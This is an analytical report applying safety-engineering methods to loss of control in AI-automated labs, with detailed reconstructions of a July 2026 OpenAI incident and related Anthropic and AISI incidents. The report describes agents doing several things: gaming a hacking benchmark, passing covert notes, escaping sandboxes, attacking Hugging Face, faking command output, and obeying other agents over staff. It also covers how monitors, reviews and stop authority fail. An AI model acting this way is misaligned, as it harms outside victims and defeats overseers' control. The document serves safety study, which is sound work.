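1. The agent has more permissions than its task needs.
2. The lab merges AI-generated work without an effective independent check.
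3. Only automated programs filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person.
4. The safeguards don't match the abilities or independence of the model in use.
5. The agent works on a problem beyond what the lab has tested it for.
6. The agent acts faster than the lab can detect a problem and intervene.
7. The system under evaluation influences the tests, monitors or training data.
8. The lab depends on the agent in ways that prevent it from safely undoing changes or shutting the agent down.

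The paper follows hazard 4 through the rest of the method. Inverting it gives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual abilities. If the model outgrows them, the lab must notice and either strengthen the safeguards or limit the model to work they can cover. If losses have already occurred, the lab must halt the model, audit everything it did while the safeguards were inadequate, and keep it halted until the safeguards have been shown to work against a model that capable.

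One way for the safety team to enforce this is to stop an instance of the agent, but the stop command is unsafe if it comes too late. Besides slow approval and a queued alert, the appendix gives two other causes: the alert might be buried among routine messages from other work, or automated systems might have picked up the harmful code before the command arrived.

The last of these needs a different remedy, because it shortens the time to loss instead of lengthening the response. If a lab's systems automatically deploy a merged change after 4 minutes and the safety team takes 10 minutes to stop an agent, the team could halve its response time and still be too late. It would do better to delay each deployment, or to make sure it can withdraw a change from every system that has received it.

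Because the method is traceable, a reader can check each link in the chain, and some links are doubtful. The appendix doesn't connect the late stop command to hazard 6, the hazard that fits it best. The constraint for hazard 6 is also poorly worded, because it requires detection and intervention times "shorter than the AI system's operational velocity", which compares a length of time with a speed. An engineer would need to know how long a specific harm takes to occur before testing a system against this constraint.

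The researchers examined seven control actions and found 22 ways they could be unsafe. One action is to replace the agent's output with an answer from a more trusted model. The table has no entry for making the replacement too late, although a replacement is useless once someone has acted on the original. Approving a merge isn't among the seven actions, even though hazard 2 is about merging without a proper check. This omission is harder to spot because it leaves no empty cell in the table.

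A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers report were independently verified. The scenarios were far too detailed for such a simple diagram, so another instance of the model sorted them into types. The text puts the number of types at about 30, but the table lists 35.

Several of the types concern trust and responsibility. An engineer whose agent has done good work for months may stop checking it. Two controllers may each assume that the other is handling a problem. People may get used to false alarms, or may know the safe course but expect to be penalized for taking it. One of these problems can lead to another. A team that has missed an incident may overreact by stopping agents at the slightest sign of trouble, and after enough false alarms, staff may hesitate to issue or obey the next stop command, even when the danger is real.

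None of this is specific to AI, and much of the list would also apply to a refinery. That is good evidence that the method transfers, but it also means the analysis found fewer new kinds of failure than you might expect from the number of scenarios.

The sorting seems to have introduced mistakes. One type describes code that is safe on its own but creates a vulnerability when combined with existing code. The table links it to the agent *failing to write* code, but it clearly belongs with the agent writing harmful code. The entry for harmful code, which covers security holes and backdoors and is probably the most alarming of the 22, has only one type of cause, excessive trust. The original scenarios averaged about 11 per entry, so some causes were probably lost in the sorting. The researchers warn readers to treat the types as candidates, not a complete list. But a lab that copied this procedure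 would need people to check the model's sorting as well as its scenarios.

### FRAM and the slow weakening of controls

Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to ask whether a lab could lose control while everyone was doing an acceptable job. They modelled six functions, four of which vary from one task to the next: an engineer sets a task and submits the result, the agent writes and runs code, the lab checks and merges the change, and the lab monitors the agent's activity. They assumed that the other two, providing computing infrastructure and setting policies and permissions, stay stable during a single task.

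Most of the variation converges on the merge decision, which depends on the engineer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the lab's review policy and the monitor's risk score. But monitoring happens after the agent's session ends, so the score may arrive after the code is merged. Policy also matters because it affects all four varying functions at once.

The researchers then imagined several functions being performed as loosely as people would normally accept. The engineer writes a vague instruction and approves the agent's steps without reading them. The agent produces subtly faulty code with a convincing explanation, and the reviewer skims it. Each of these happens every day. From such combinations, the researchers derived four patterns in which control weakens although nothing has failed.

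In one pattern, permissions, monitoring and review drift together through small, sensible adjustments. The researchers' main point is that these adjustments are correlated. They all result from pressure to be productive, fatigue from false alarms and growing trust in the agent, so they all reduce the margin of safety.

Suppose, for illustration, that the engineer, the reviewer and the monitor each catch 80% of harmful changes, and their misses are unrelated. Of every 1,000 harmful changes, eight will get past all three. If each catch rate drifts down to 60%, the number rises to 64, eight times as many. If the three also come to miss the same changes, perhaps because they all follow the same outdated policy, as many as 400 could get through. A lab that looked at each check separately would see only the drop from 80% to 60%, not the much larger rise in harmful changes that get past all three.

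In another pattern, a gap in monitoring opens suddenly when a lab upgrades its agent but not its monitors. The risk is greater when staff get a new model before testing is complete, which the safety officer can authorise. Unlike drift, an upgrade has a known date, so a lab could keep the new model on restricted work until it had recalibrated its monitors. It is unclear how large the gap would be, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning might work nearly as well on the new model. Only a test at the lab could show whether it does.

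The third pattern is a loop: the agent's code enters the codebase, which the agent then reads as context for its next task. For example, an agent might tend not to check whether a login has expired. If the tests it writes don't look for the check either and later agents copy the omission, then after a year reviewers may see code without the check as normal. A lab could protect itself by keeping some tests that no agent has written or edited, though this would take deliberate effort where agents write most of the code.

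The last pattern concerns the explanation that comes with the agent's code. A reviewer who reads it first may check whether the code does what the agent intended instead of whether the code is safe. The researchers say this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. A lab could hide the explanation until the reviewer has written down what the code appears to do, though this would slow reviews. The paper includes no measurements of the effect, and an experiment would be needed to find out how many faults reviewers miss because they read the explanation first.

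Carlucci and colleagues kept four patterns and discarded two others. In one of the discarded patterns, data leaked as a side effect of the agent's work, which they judged unrealistic given the generic lab's safeguards. A lab with weaker safeguards should reconsider that pattern. In the other, the control infrastructure itself decayed, which turned out to be a matter of ordinary software quality management.

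FRAM assumes that technology varies little. The researchers set this assumption aside and treated the agent as varying as much as a person does, but working at machine speed and without the social accountability that restrains people. Their model also treats speed as a cause of variation, because engineers and reviewers who receive work very quickly may feel less need to examine it.

One of their simplifications is harder to defend. They left reviewers' time out of the table of functions, on the grounds that it is always available in normal operation. But in their own account of drift, a growing number of changes compete for a fixed amount of reviewers' attention, so a lab that repeated the analysis should include reviewers' time.

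### What the combination adds

Each method produced a finding that the others had no obvious way of reaching. Only STECA involved systematically checking who owns each duty. STPA showed how a correct command can fail because of delay, and FRAM showed how good controls can weaken with no failure to trace. The results also fit together, since STECA found that the list of commands the agent may run has no publicly identified owner, and the drift pattern describes what could happen to such a list over several months.

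The researchers recommend that future studies use STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM. They had to run all three at the same time, so nobody has tested whether this order helps. The same four people applied every method to the same documents, which makes the agreement between the methods weaker evidence. They say other analysts would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards.

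They claim that testing the model alone would have produced none of the findings. This is almost true by definition, because a test of a model's abilities can't reveal who owns a policy. A harder comparison would be with an experienced engineer who spent a few days thinking about how the lab might go wrong. The engineer would probably think of tired reviewers and late alerts, but would be less likely to notice the missing owners, because finding them takes a tedious line-by-line reading of hundreds of pages. This may be the best argument for STECA.

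Of the three analyses, the STPA covers automated research in the least detail. Its diagram contains a single agent, while the STECA table has five AI controllers and includes a setup where parallel agents share code and findings. Because the diagram has no separate box for an AI monitor, an analyst using it would have trouble finding a scenario in which the monitor and the agent share a blind spot. The researchers kept the diagram simple because a full one would have been too dense to read. Barrett and colleagues also left out groups of agents, and Sean Fillingham worked on both studies. Nobody has published an STPA of the many agents that would make up a real pipeline.

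The study doesn't rank its hazards, scenarios or patterns. The researchers argue that any ranking would need incident histories and operating data that aren't public, and that estimates made without them would look more precise than they were. This is a good reason not to publish probabilities. But a safety team with limited time still has to decide what to address first, and the researchers could have said, without giving numbers, which hazards leave the least time to intervene.

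The lack of public information was less of an obstacle than the researchers had expected. Public information was enough to build a plausible control structure, but not enough to show whether any lab's controls are drifting. This limits FRAM most, because its developers meant it for work that the analyst has watched, and documents describe how managers think the work is done. Documents also go out of date. The study relied on the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026. By the end of May, Anthropic had issued three newer versions, one of which let the trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews of its risk reports.

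Nobody compared the findings with a lab's operations, although the accident at OpenAI the following month gave investigators a real case to check the hazards against.

### Two levels of disclosure

Labs could meet most of the demands that came out of STECA and STPA by publishing a better description of their controls, including who owns each one. FRAM's patterns are about change, so outsiders would need regular measurements to detect them. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that labs report:

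- how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover;
- how long it takes to get from an alert to an intervention;
- how many changes the agents submit compared with how many the reviewers can handle;
- how good the reviews are, judged from a sample;
- how many exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules exist, and how old they are.

Publishing these figures in full could help an attacker find weak points, so the researchers propose two levels of disclosure. The public would get combined or redacted figures in safety reports. An auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contracted company, would see the complete data in confidence.

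The division is sensible, but combined figures can mislead. If a lab handles 95 alerts in 5 minutes each and leaves another 5 waiting for ten hours, the average is about 35 minutes and the median is 5. Neither figure reveals the ten-hour delays, which are the most likely to end in a loss, so the public report should also include the longest delays. A lab could also reduce its count of exceptions by turning old exceptions into standard permissions, so the auditor would need to see how the policy had changed.

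California's law already has two levels of disclosure, since developers publish their frameworks and privately submit summaries of their assessments of internal risk to the state. The summaries are due every three months unless a developer notifies the state of another reasonable schedule. The law does not require developers to submit operating figures like these.

The law's incident reporting rules may also exclude much of what the study calls loss of control. A developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A lab that could no longer reverse its agent's changes to the codebase might not have to tell the state if nobody had been hurt and the agent had deceived no one.

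## The July 2026 OpenAI accident analysed with CAST

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The intrusion began on 11 July, and OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

Most of what the public knows about the accident comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report gives a timed sequence of events. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which designs safeguards against untrustworthy models. OpenAI excluded its own handling of the incident from their study,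 so the account of who knew what inside the company comes from OpenAI.

### Signals and decisions from May to July

Many of OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, but they could fetch software from a package service that the company ran on its research network. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note on the service asking for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and leaving their own, although all of these agents were supposed to be working alone.

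By 26 May agents were also using the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time. OpenAI doesn't say which team noticed them, whom the team told or how the team interpreted them.

A month later, agents were misusing the same package service during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. They gained administrator access to the service on 26 June. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning on the research network. On-call responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the service as a message board and to move through the network. The responders advised that the run didn't need to stop.

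Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked the service out. Responders investigated the next day and found unauthorised accounts and other signs of an administrator-level break-in. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the vulnerability it had found and moved to a fresh copy. The move also erased the message board. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), published before the technical report, said the company discovered the messages in early July and revoked the agents' ability to post them. The technical report is less flattering, because it says the leaders handling the incident weren't aware of the board.

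Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC and had a new message board that afternoon. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. On 11 and 12 July, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control over several clusters in under 13 hours.

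No one at OpenAI stopped the agents. A large share of them, including the attack's main coordinators, ended abruptly at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own infrastructure led staff to stop the tests, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. According to Willison (2026), who built a timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. By then Hugging Face had called in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New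 reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

People at OpenAI therefore had three warnings before the intrusion:

| Date | Signal | Who had it | What followed | Days before the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet | An unnamed internal team | No known response | 46 |
| 27 June | Network scanning, traced to agents with a message board | On-call responders | The run continues | 14 |
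| 5 July | Administrator-level break-in on the package service | Responders and security leaders | Repairs, then a restart on 7 July | 6 |

27 June was a Saturday, 5 July was the Sunday of a holiday weekend, and the alert on 19 July also came on a Sunday. An investigator would want to know how many people were on duty and how senior they were, but neither report gives this information.

### What the agents were trying to do

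The attack on Hugging Face grew out of an attempt to cheat on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents used a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it.

The agents could have stopped there, because OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted those answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool a check that OpenAI hadn't installed. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were interested in Hugging Face mostly because they hoped to find clues about how the scorer worked.

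In STAMP's terms, the agents were controllers with a false process model, which led them to do far more damage than they would have done with an accurate one. Agents that cheated with better information would probably have left Hugging Face alone.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. A few refused. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it thought this was unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as permission, although the other agent had no authority to give it. Some agents coordinated others by handing out assignments and calling holds, so by 10 July a second control structure was running inside OpenAI's own. No one at the company had designed this second structure or could see it.

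### Losses, hazards and controllers

Nobody appears to have published a CAST or STAMP analysis of the accident. Carnegie Mellon SEI's *Applications of CAST to AI Incidents* (2025) predates it by ten months. The analysis below is this reference's own. Its events come from public documents, but most of its claims about people's beliefs are inferred.

Hugging Face suffered the most obvious losses. The agents ran code on 41 of its production machines, took credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user of another, unnamed service. OpenAI lost control of part of its research infrastructure. It also could not use its test results, because agents that cheat together reveal little about what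 one agent can do alone. It delayed its most advanced training runs while it dealt with the consequences.

An analyst who counted only the company's losses, as Mylius and Carlucci and colleagues did, would leave out Hugging Face. The Cloud Security Alliance compares the event to an industrial accident that harms people downwind, because Hugging Face had no contract covering OpenAI's tests and never agreed to bear their risks.

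Two hazards cover these losses:

- Agents in training or under test can act on systems outside their environment.
- A run continues after its isolation has failed.

Executives and board committees sat at the top of the control structure and set policy and resources. Security leaders decided how to respond to incidents, on-call responders took the alerts, and research and evaluation teams chose the tasks, the safeguards and the agents' budgets. Below them, software launched the agents, which acted on the package service. Feedback could travel up the structure in three ways. Network monitoring sent alerts to the responders, staff sometimes noticed things themselves, and OpenAI had AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company ran those monitors on many of its main training runs and a significant majority of internal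 coding work, but not on these tests.

### Why each decision seemed reasonable

The evaluation team switched off the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products so that it could measure the most a model could do. This was a sound way to test, because leaving them on would have understated the danger. The team presumably trusted the sandbox, which OpenAI had tested. But with the safeguards off, containment depended on the sandbox and its supporting services, one of which was shared by thousands of agents.

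The team had also set some tasks that couldn't be solved honestly. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. This is an unintended result of how people build such tests, and it does little harm when an agent gives up after an hour. These agents had budgets large enough to run for days, and the main model's training had made it unusually persistent.

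The team that noticed the messages in late May had the earliest chance to raise the alarm. Agents often cheat in training, and researchers at OpenAI routinely patch the tricks they find. Someone who saw an agent leave a note or open a forbidden website could easily have taken it for another trick to patch. OpenAI now says that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. If so, the team may have had no obvious place to send a report, and teams in that position tend not to share what they know.

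The on-call responders of 27 June are harder to judge, because OpenAI gives no reason for their advice. The most likely explanation is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so a network scan that would have been worrying in another context looked like part of the agent's task. To recognise the danger, the responders needed to know that agents had reached the internet a month before and had gained administrator access to the service only the previous day. Nothing in the public record suggests that they knew either. They also only "advised" that stopping wasn't required, and OpenAI doesn't say whom they advised or who would have made the decision.

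By 5 July the security leaders knew that something had taken over the package service. They removed its access, closed the hole, rebuilt the service and told the vendor about the flaw. These steps are good practice after a break-in, and they work when the intruder is outside and has to find another way in. But this break-in came from the company's own test, and two days later OpenAI approved restarting that test with at least tens of thousands of agents. The leaders' process model seems to have included the software flaw but not the longer-lasting problem, which was that the agents looked for such flaws.

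Rebuilding the service couldn't undo what the models had learned, either. The main model had trained during the weeks when agents had a message board and internet access, and OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply over one of its training runs. A hint of this came on 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. To anyone checking the repair, the failures would have looked like proof that it worked, but they may also have been evidence that agents were still trying to make outside connections.

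The worst failure is probably that the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board on 5 July, eight days after responders had found it. OpenAI's security staff knew, but the information didn't reach the leaders. If it had, they might have asked why agents that were meant to work alone were communicating with each other, which a software vulnerability doesn't explain.

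Too little information is public to reconstruct what the executives believed. Decisions at their level determined where OpenAI focused its monitoring and how clearly it assigned the authority to stop a run. Concentrating on coding agents made sense while tests seemed safely contained, since coding agents work on the company's real systems. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to this sort of incident. If so, an investigator would need to find out who received the warning and what else competed for their attention that week.

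Hugging Face's defences had a similar fault. According to the company's account, quoted in *Deviant Machines* (2026), its security software connected the early signs and detected an attack, but didn't give the alert a high enough priority to page the on-call team. The intrusion there also took place mostly over a weekend.

Some recommendations follow directly from this reading. Before restarting a test in which agents broke the limits, a lab should be able to explain why they did it as well as how. Anyone handling an incident on a shared service should automatically see every earlier alert that involved that service. Responders to a hacking test need a list of the systems the agents are allowed to access, so they can tell the test from a break-in. A lab can easily check that such changes work by planting a harmless note of the kind an agent might leave and timing how long it takes to reach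 the person who approves restarts.

### How much of it was machine speed

The timing formula from control theory classifies these failures fairly well. For the late-May signal, detection took almost no time, because the team noticed the internet access at around the time it began. But in the 46 days before the intrusion, the report reached no one who acted on it. OpenAI could have taken a month to pass the report on and still had two weeks to decide what to do, so the agents' speed did not make a timely response impossible.

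The same is true of the 27 June alert, though less clearly, since the responders did investigate and reached a decision. Their decision was wrong rather than late, so a faster response would not have prevented the mistake.

Response speed matters more after the restart. The agents' first confirmed access to Hugging Face's internal secrets came on 11 July, a little over three days after they regained internet access. That is little time for a company to notice a new kind of behaviour, understand it and agree on what to do, but plenty for someone who is paged and has the power to stop a run. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

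Supervisors needed to read only one message on the board to justify stopping the run, because any of them would have shown that agents in separate sandboxes were communicating. No person could have kept up with the whole board. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Over the whole period the agents averaged about 14,000 messages and files a day, while a person who read one every ten seconds for eight hours would get through 2,880.

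On 19 July staff received an alert at 12:03 UTC but still responded too slowly. By 14:43 agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, and responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. An intervention latency of five and a half hours would be respectable against a human intruder, but here it gave the agents nearly three more hours after they had read the secrets. If staff had paused everything within half an hour of the alert, the pause would have come about two hours before 14:43.

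So the accident happened mostly because reporting was slow, and machine speed mostly explains how big it became. This favours methods like CAST, which were built to find lost reports and unclear authority. Earlier reporting would not necessarily have prevented every accident of this type. If OpenAI had stopped the runs in May but kept the same training tasks, a later model might well have found a different shared service.

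### Scoring the June hazards against the accident

The table below scores the eight hazards from the desk study by Carlucci and colleagues. Each score is a judgement made with hindsight, and another reader could reasonably change two or three of them.

| Hazard | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent has more permissions than its task needs | Hit | Agents that only needed to fetch software could also leave files for other agents |
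| 2. AI-generated work is merged without an independent check | Not involved | Merged code played no known part |
| 3. Only programs filter critical monitoring data before people see it | Not involved | People saw the early signs, and the monitors that read agents' reasoning weren't running |
| 4. Safeguards don't match the model | Hit | An unusually persistent model defeated controls that OpenAI had tested |
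| 5. The agent works beyond what the lab has tested it for | Partial | Some tasks had no known solution, but any test of a model's limits involves unfamiliar work |
| 6. The agent is faster than detection and intervention | Partial | True on 19 July, but people had weeks to act on earlier signals |
| 7. The system under evaluation influences the tests, monitors or training data | Hit | Agents altered records of their own actions and, on 19 July, took over parts of the test setup |
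| 8. Dependence on the agent prevents safe rollback or shutdown | Not involved | OpenAI took the service offline and stopped the runs once it decided to |

Three of the eight hazards matched the accident and two partly matched, but some are broad enough to fit almost anything. Two of them also fit Knight Capital's trading loss of 2012, which involved no AI agent. Hazard 4 fits once "model" is replaced with "trading program", because the firm's limits weren't connected to anything that could stop orders. Hazard 6 fits the Knight Capital loss better than it fits the OpenAI accident. A match is weak evidence that the list anticipated a break-in by AI agents if the hazard describes a stockbroker's faulty software equally well.

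The desk study does deserve credit for Hazard 7, which has no counterpart at Knight and describes in detail something that happened at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had made a command appear to return something it hadn't. All of these cases were small trials. The desk study predicted that this hazard would develop slowly, as agents' code became the standard for judging later code, whereas these agents set out to deceive the scorer.

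The list of eight hazards was also incomplete, and its omissions matter more than the hazards that played no part in the accident, since a single accident needn't involve every hazard. None of the eight covers communication between agents, which turned separate attempts at cheating into a joint operation. In their appendix's description of a typical lab, the researchers write that labs recognise the risk of models finding unmonitored channels and of agents using messages to get around the limits on each agent. But their STPA diagram reduced the lab to a single agent, which removed this risk from the analysis. The list also omits tasks with no honest solution.

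Their 35 types of loss scenario contain closer matches. One describes a controller who accurately sees what a system is doing but whose idea of a threat doesn't cover it, which fits the responders on 27 June fairly well. Another describes an agent that works around a restriction that blocks it. But the table connects that type only to unnecessary permission changes and to an agent failing to run commands it needs, so it would not have led a safety team there from "the agent runs commands beyond its task".

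The most impressive result was STECA's finding that no public document named anyone with the power to pause a distrusted model. In August, OpenAI said the changes it was making included clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve its restart. This suggests that the gap in the documents reflected real uncertainty inside at least one company, though it doesn't prove that nobody had the power on 27 June. STECA's finding was also specific enough that it could have turned out to be wrong.

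Mylius's study of an agent leaking company data fits the accident about as well, since OpenAI's investigators found that a key to the package service had ended up on an outside site. He also listed unauthorised communication channels as a hazard but did not analyse them. His scenario of a late shutdown is close to the events of June but gets the people wrong. He imagined security staff who lacked the authority to overrule research leaders, but at OpenAI the on-call responders thought the run could continue.

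### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI describes the accident as an outlier that resulted from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, agents that persisted with them for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. It also accepts that it left its product safeguards off these tests and handled early warnings badly. Its technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the company's summary, published the same day, says that they "should have".

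The combination may not have been very rare. Agents first wrote a file to the package service in April. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model picked up material the earlier agents had left behind and regained administrator access. Researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved generally tended to set up improvised message boards. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reproduced the first step of the accident outside OpenAI. In its offline test, agents that couldn't finish a task asked for help on a channel nobody had assigned to them. The later steps depended on particular flaws in particular software, so the full sequence may well be unusual even if its first step is common.

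Critics have focused on how early OpenAI had warning signs and on how it trained its agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* stresses that staff knew in late May that models were reaching the internet, and that OpenAI's own training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. OpenAI's report supports both points. In one training task, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to imitate, copied the answer and earned a high reward. The term "misaligned behaviour" is therefore slightly generous to OpenAI, since its training had rewarded agents for behaving this way.

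Others want outsiders to have more say. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study. IAPS wants governments to regulate how companies use models internally. The Next Web adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI never put it on the market. Regulators who wait for a product launch would have had nothing to examine until after the attack on Hugging Face.

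OpenAI's most reassuring claims are about what its present safeguards would have done. In early experiments, agents given the company's product setup and instructions were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The monitors that read agents' reasoning flagged the dangerous activity when OpenAI ran them on the old records. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from the accident to improve its monitors for this kind of behaviour, so the results don't test how the monitors would handle behaviour OpenAI hasn't anticipated. An alert also doesn't guarantee that anyone will intervene. The run continued on 27 June even though OpenAI had an alert, an investigation and a correct account of what the agents were doing.

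A new rule for the most severe alerts addresses this most directly. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is false. This reverses the default in June, when someone had to be convinced that the run was dangerous before it would stop. The rule would have required a pause if it had been applied on 27 June, because the alert was true. But OpenAI describes the rule as part of its monitoring of agents' reasoning, and the June alert came from a network security tool. In August the company was still developing its rules for when security signals of that kind must be escalated.

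## AcciMap, HFACS and the evidence investigators need

New rules for responders fix problems at only one company. Within weeks of the July accident at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also reported that agents in their own hacking tests had attacked real systems. Investigators who study one organisation can easily miss causes that all three share. CAST can include regulators and suppliers, but the public evidence on the OpenAI accident stopped at the level of the executives. An AcciMap starts with levels for government and industry already drawn, so an investigator has to fill them in or leave them visibly blank.

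### The attacks at Anthropic and AISI

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the accident, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into another organisation's systems. Anthropic could contact two of the three victims at first, and neither had noticed the break-in.

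An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. In each one, Claude was given a fictional network to break into and told that it had no internet access. The machines were actually online because Irregular and Anthropic had misunderstood each other. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped after identifying the company as real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search.

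AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when a general security monitor flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from. Staff then contained the incident within about an hour.

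### From the law down to the test environment

Nobody appears to have published an AcciMap of these incidents, so the one below is original to this report. Its top level is the law. California's SB 53 gives the largest developers 15 days from discovery to tell the state about a critical safety incident. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI didn't have to report the July accident, because it fell below the law's threshold of harm and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

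The exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests. It is part of the clause about models that deceive their developer, and it covers only evaluations designed to bring out such deception. ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI should have reported the agents' attempts to falsify their own records. The lawyer would still have to show that those attempts had materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

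A broader law might have helped, but only by requiring a report on the earliest warning. A report on the late-May signal would have been due around 10 June, a month before the intrusion. A report on the 27 June alert wouldn't have been due until 12 July, the day after the intrusion began. Because the 15-day deadline runs from discovery, even a very broad law wouldn't have required a report on Anthropic's January incident before August.

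The level below the law is the industry. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain red lines. No source supports drawing a causal arrow from competition to poorly monitored tests. AISI is a reason to doubt that link, since it has no product to sell and still ran its exercise without live monitoring.

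AISI's more ordinary explanation is that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. This is another case of Leplat's asynchronous evolution.

Outside partners matter because a lab may not control the environment its model runs in. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in one vendor's tests, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. The supply chain problem explains how Claude got online, but not what it did there. Mythos 5 also attacked strangers in AISI's exercise, where nobody had left a connection open by mistake. Partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

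The table lists the map's arrows, from the top level down.

| Level | Cause | Effect | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | California's law covers few incidents during testing | Labs can keep early warnings to themselves | KQED; no evidence that a report would have prevented an attack |
| Industry | Companies object to a stricter safety law | California softens the bill before passing it | KQED; no evidence that this changed the reporting rule |
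| Industry | Labs compete to release models | Tests get less isolation and monitoring | Unsupported |
| Management | AISI relies on an outdated judgement of risk | Agents can contact real people | AISI |
| Management | Staff are in a hurry to test new models | Nobody checks whether the test machines are offline | Unsupported |
| Outside partners | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstand each other | The test machines have internet access | Anthropic |
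| Evaluation practice | Testers switch off safeguards to measure full ability | Fewer barriers stand between an agent and an attack | OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI |
| Evaluation practice | A task has no permitted solution, or seems to have none | Agents try forbidden ones | AISI, in part |

Nearly all the well-supported arrows are in the lower half of the table. The organisations that ran the tests wrote most of the accounts, and they wrote about things their own staff could fix, so this pattern doesn't show that law and competition mattered less. Nobody has investigated the levels above those organisations, so for now AcciMap is mostly useful for identifying questions about those levels.

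The method is more useful for comparing organisations. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, makes a similar comparison without a diagram. It identifies three conditions common to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some route to the internet.

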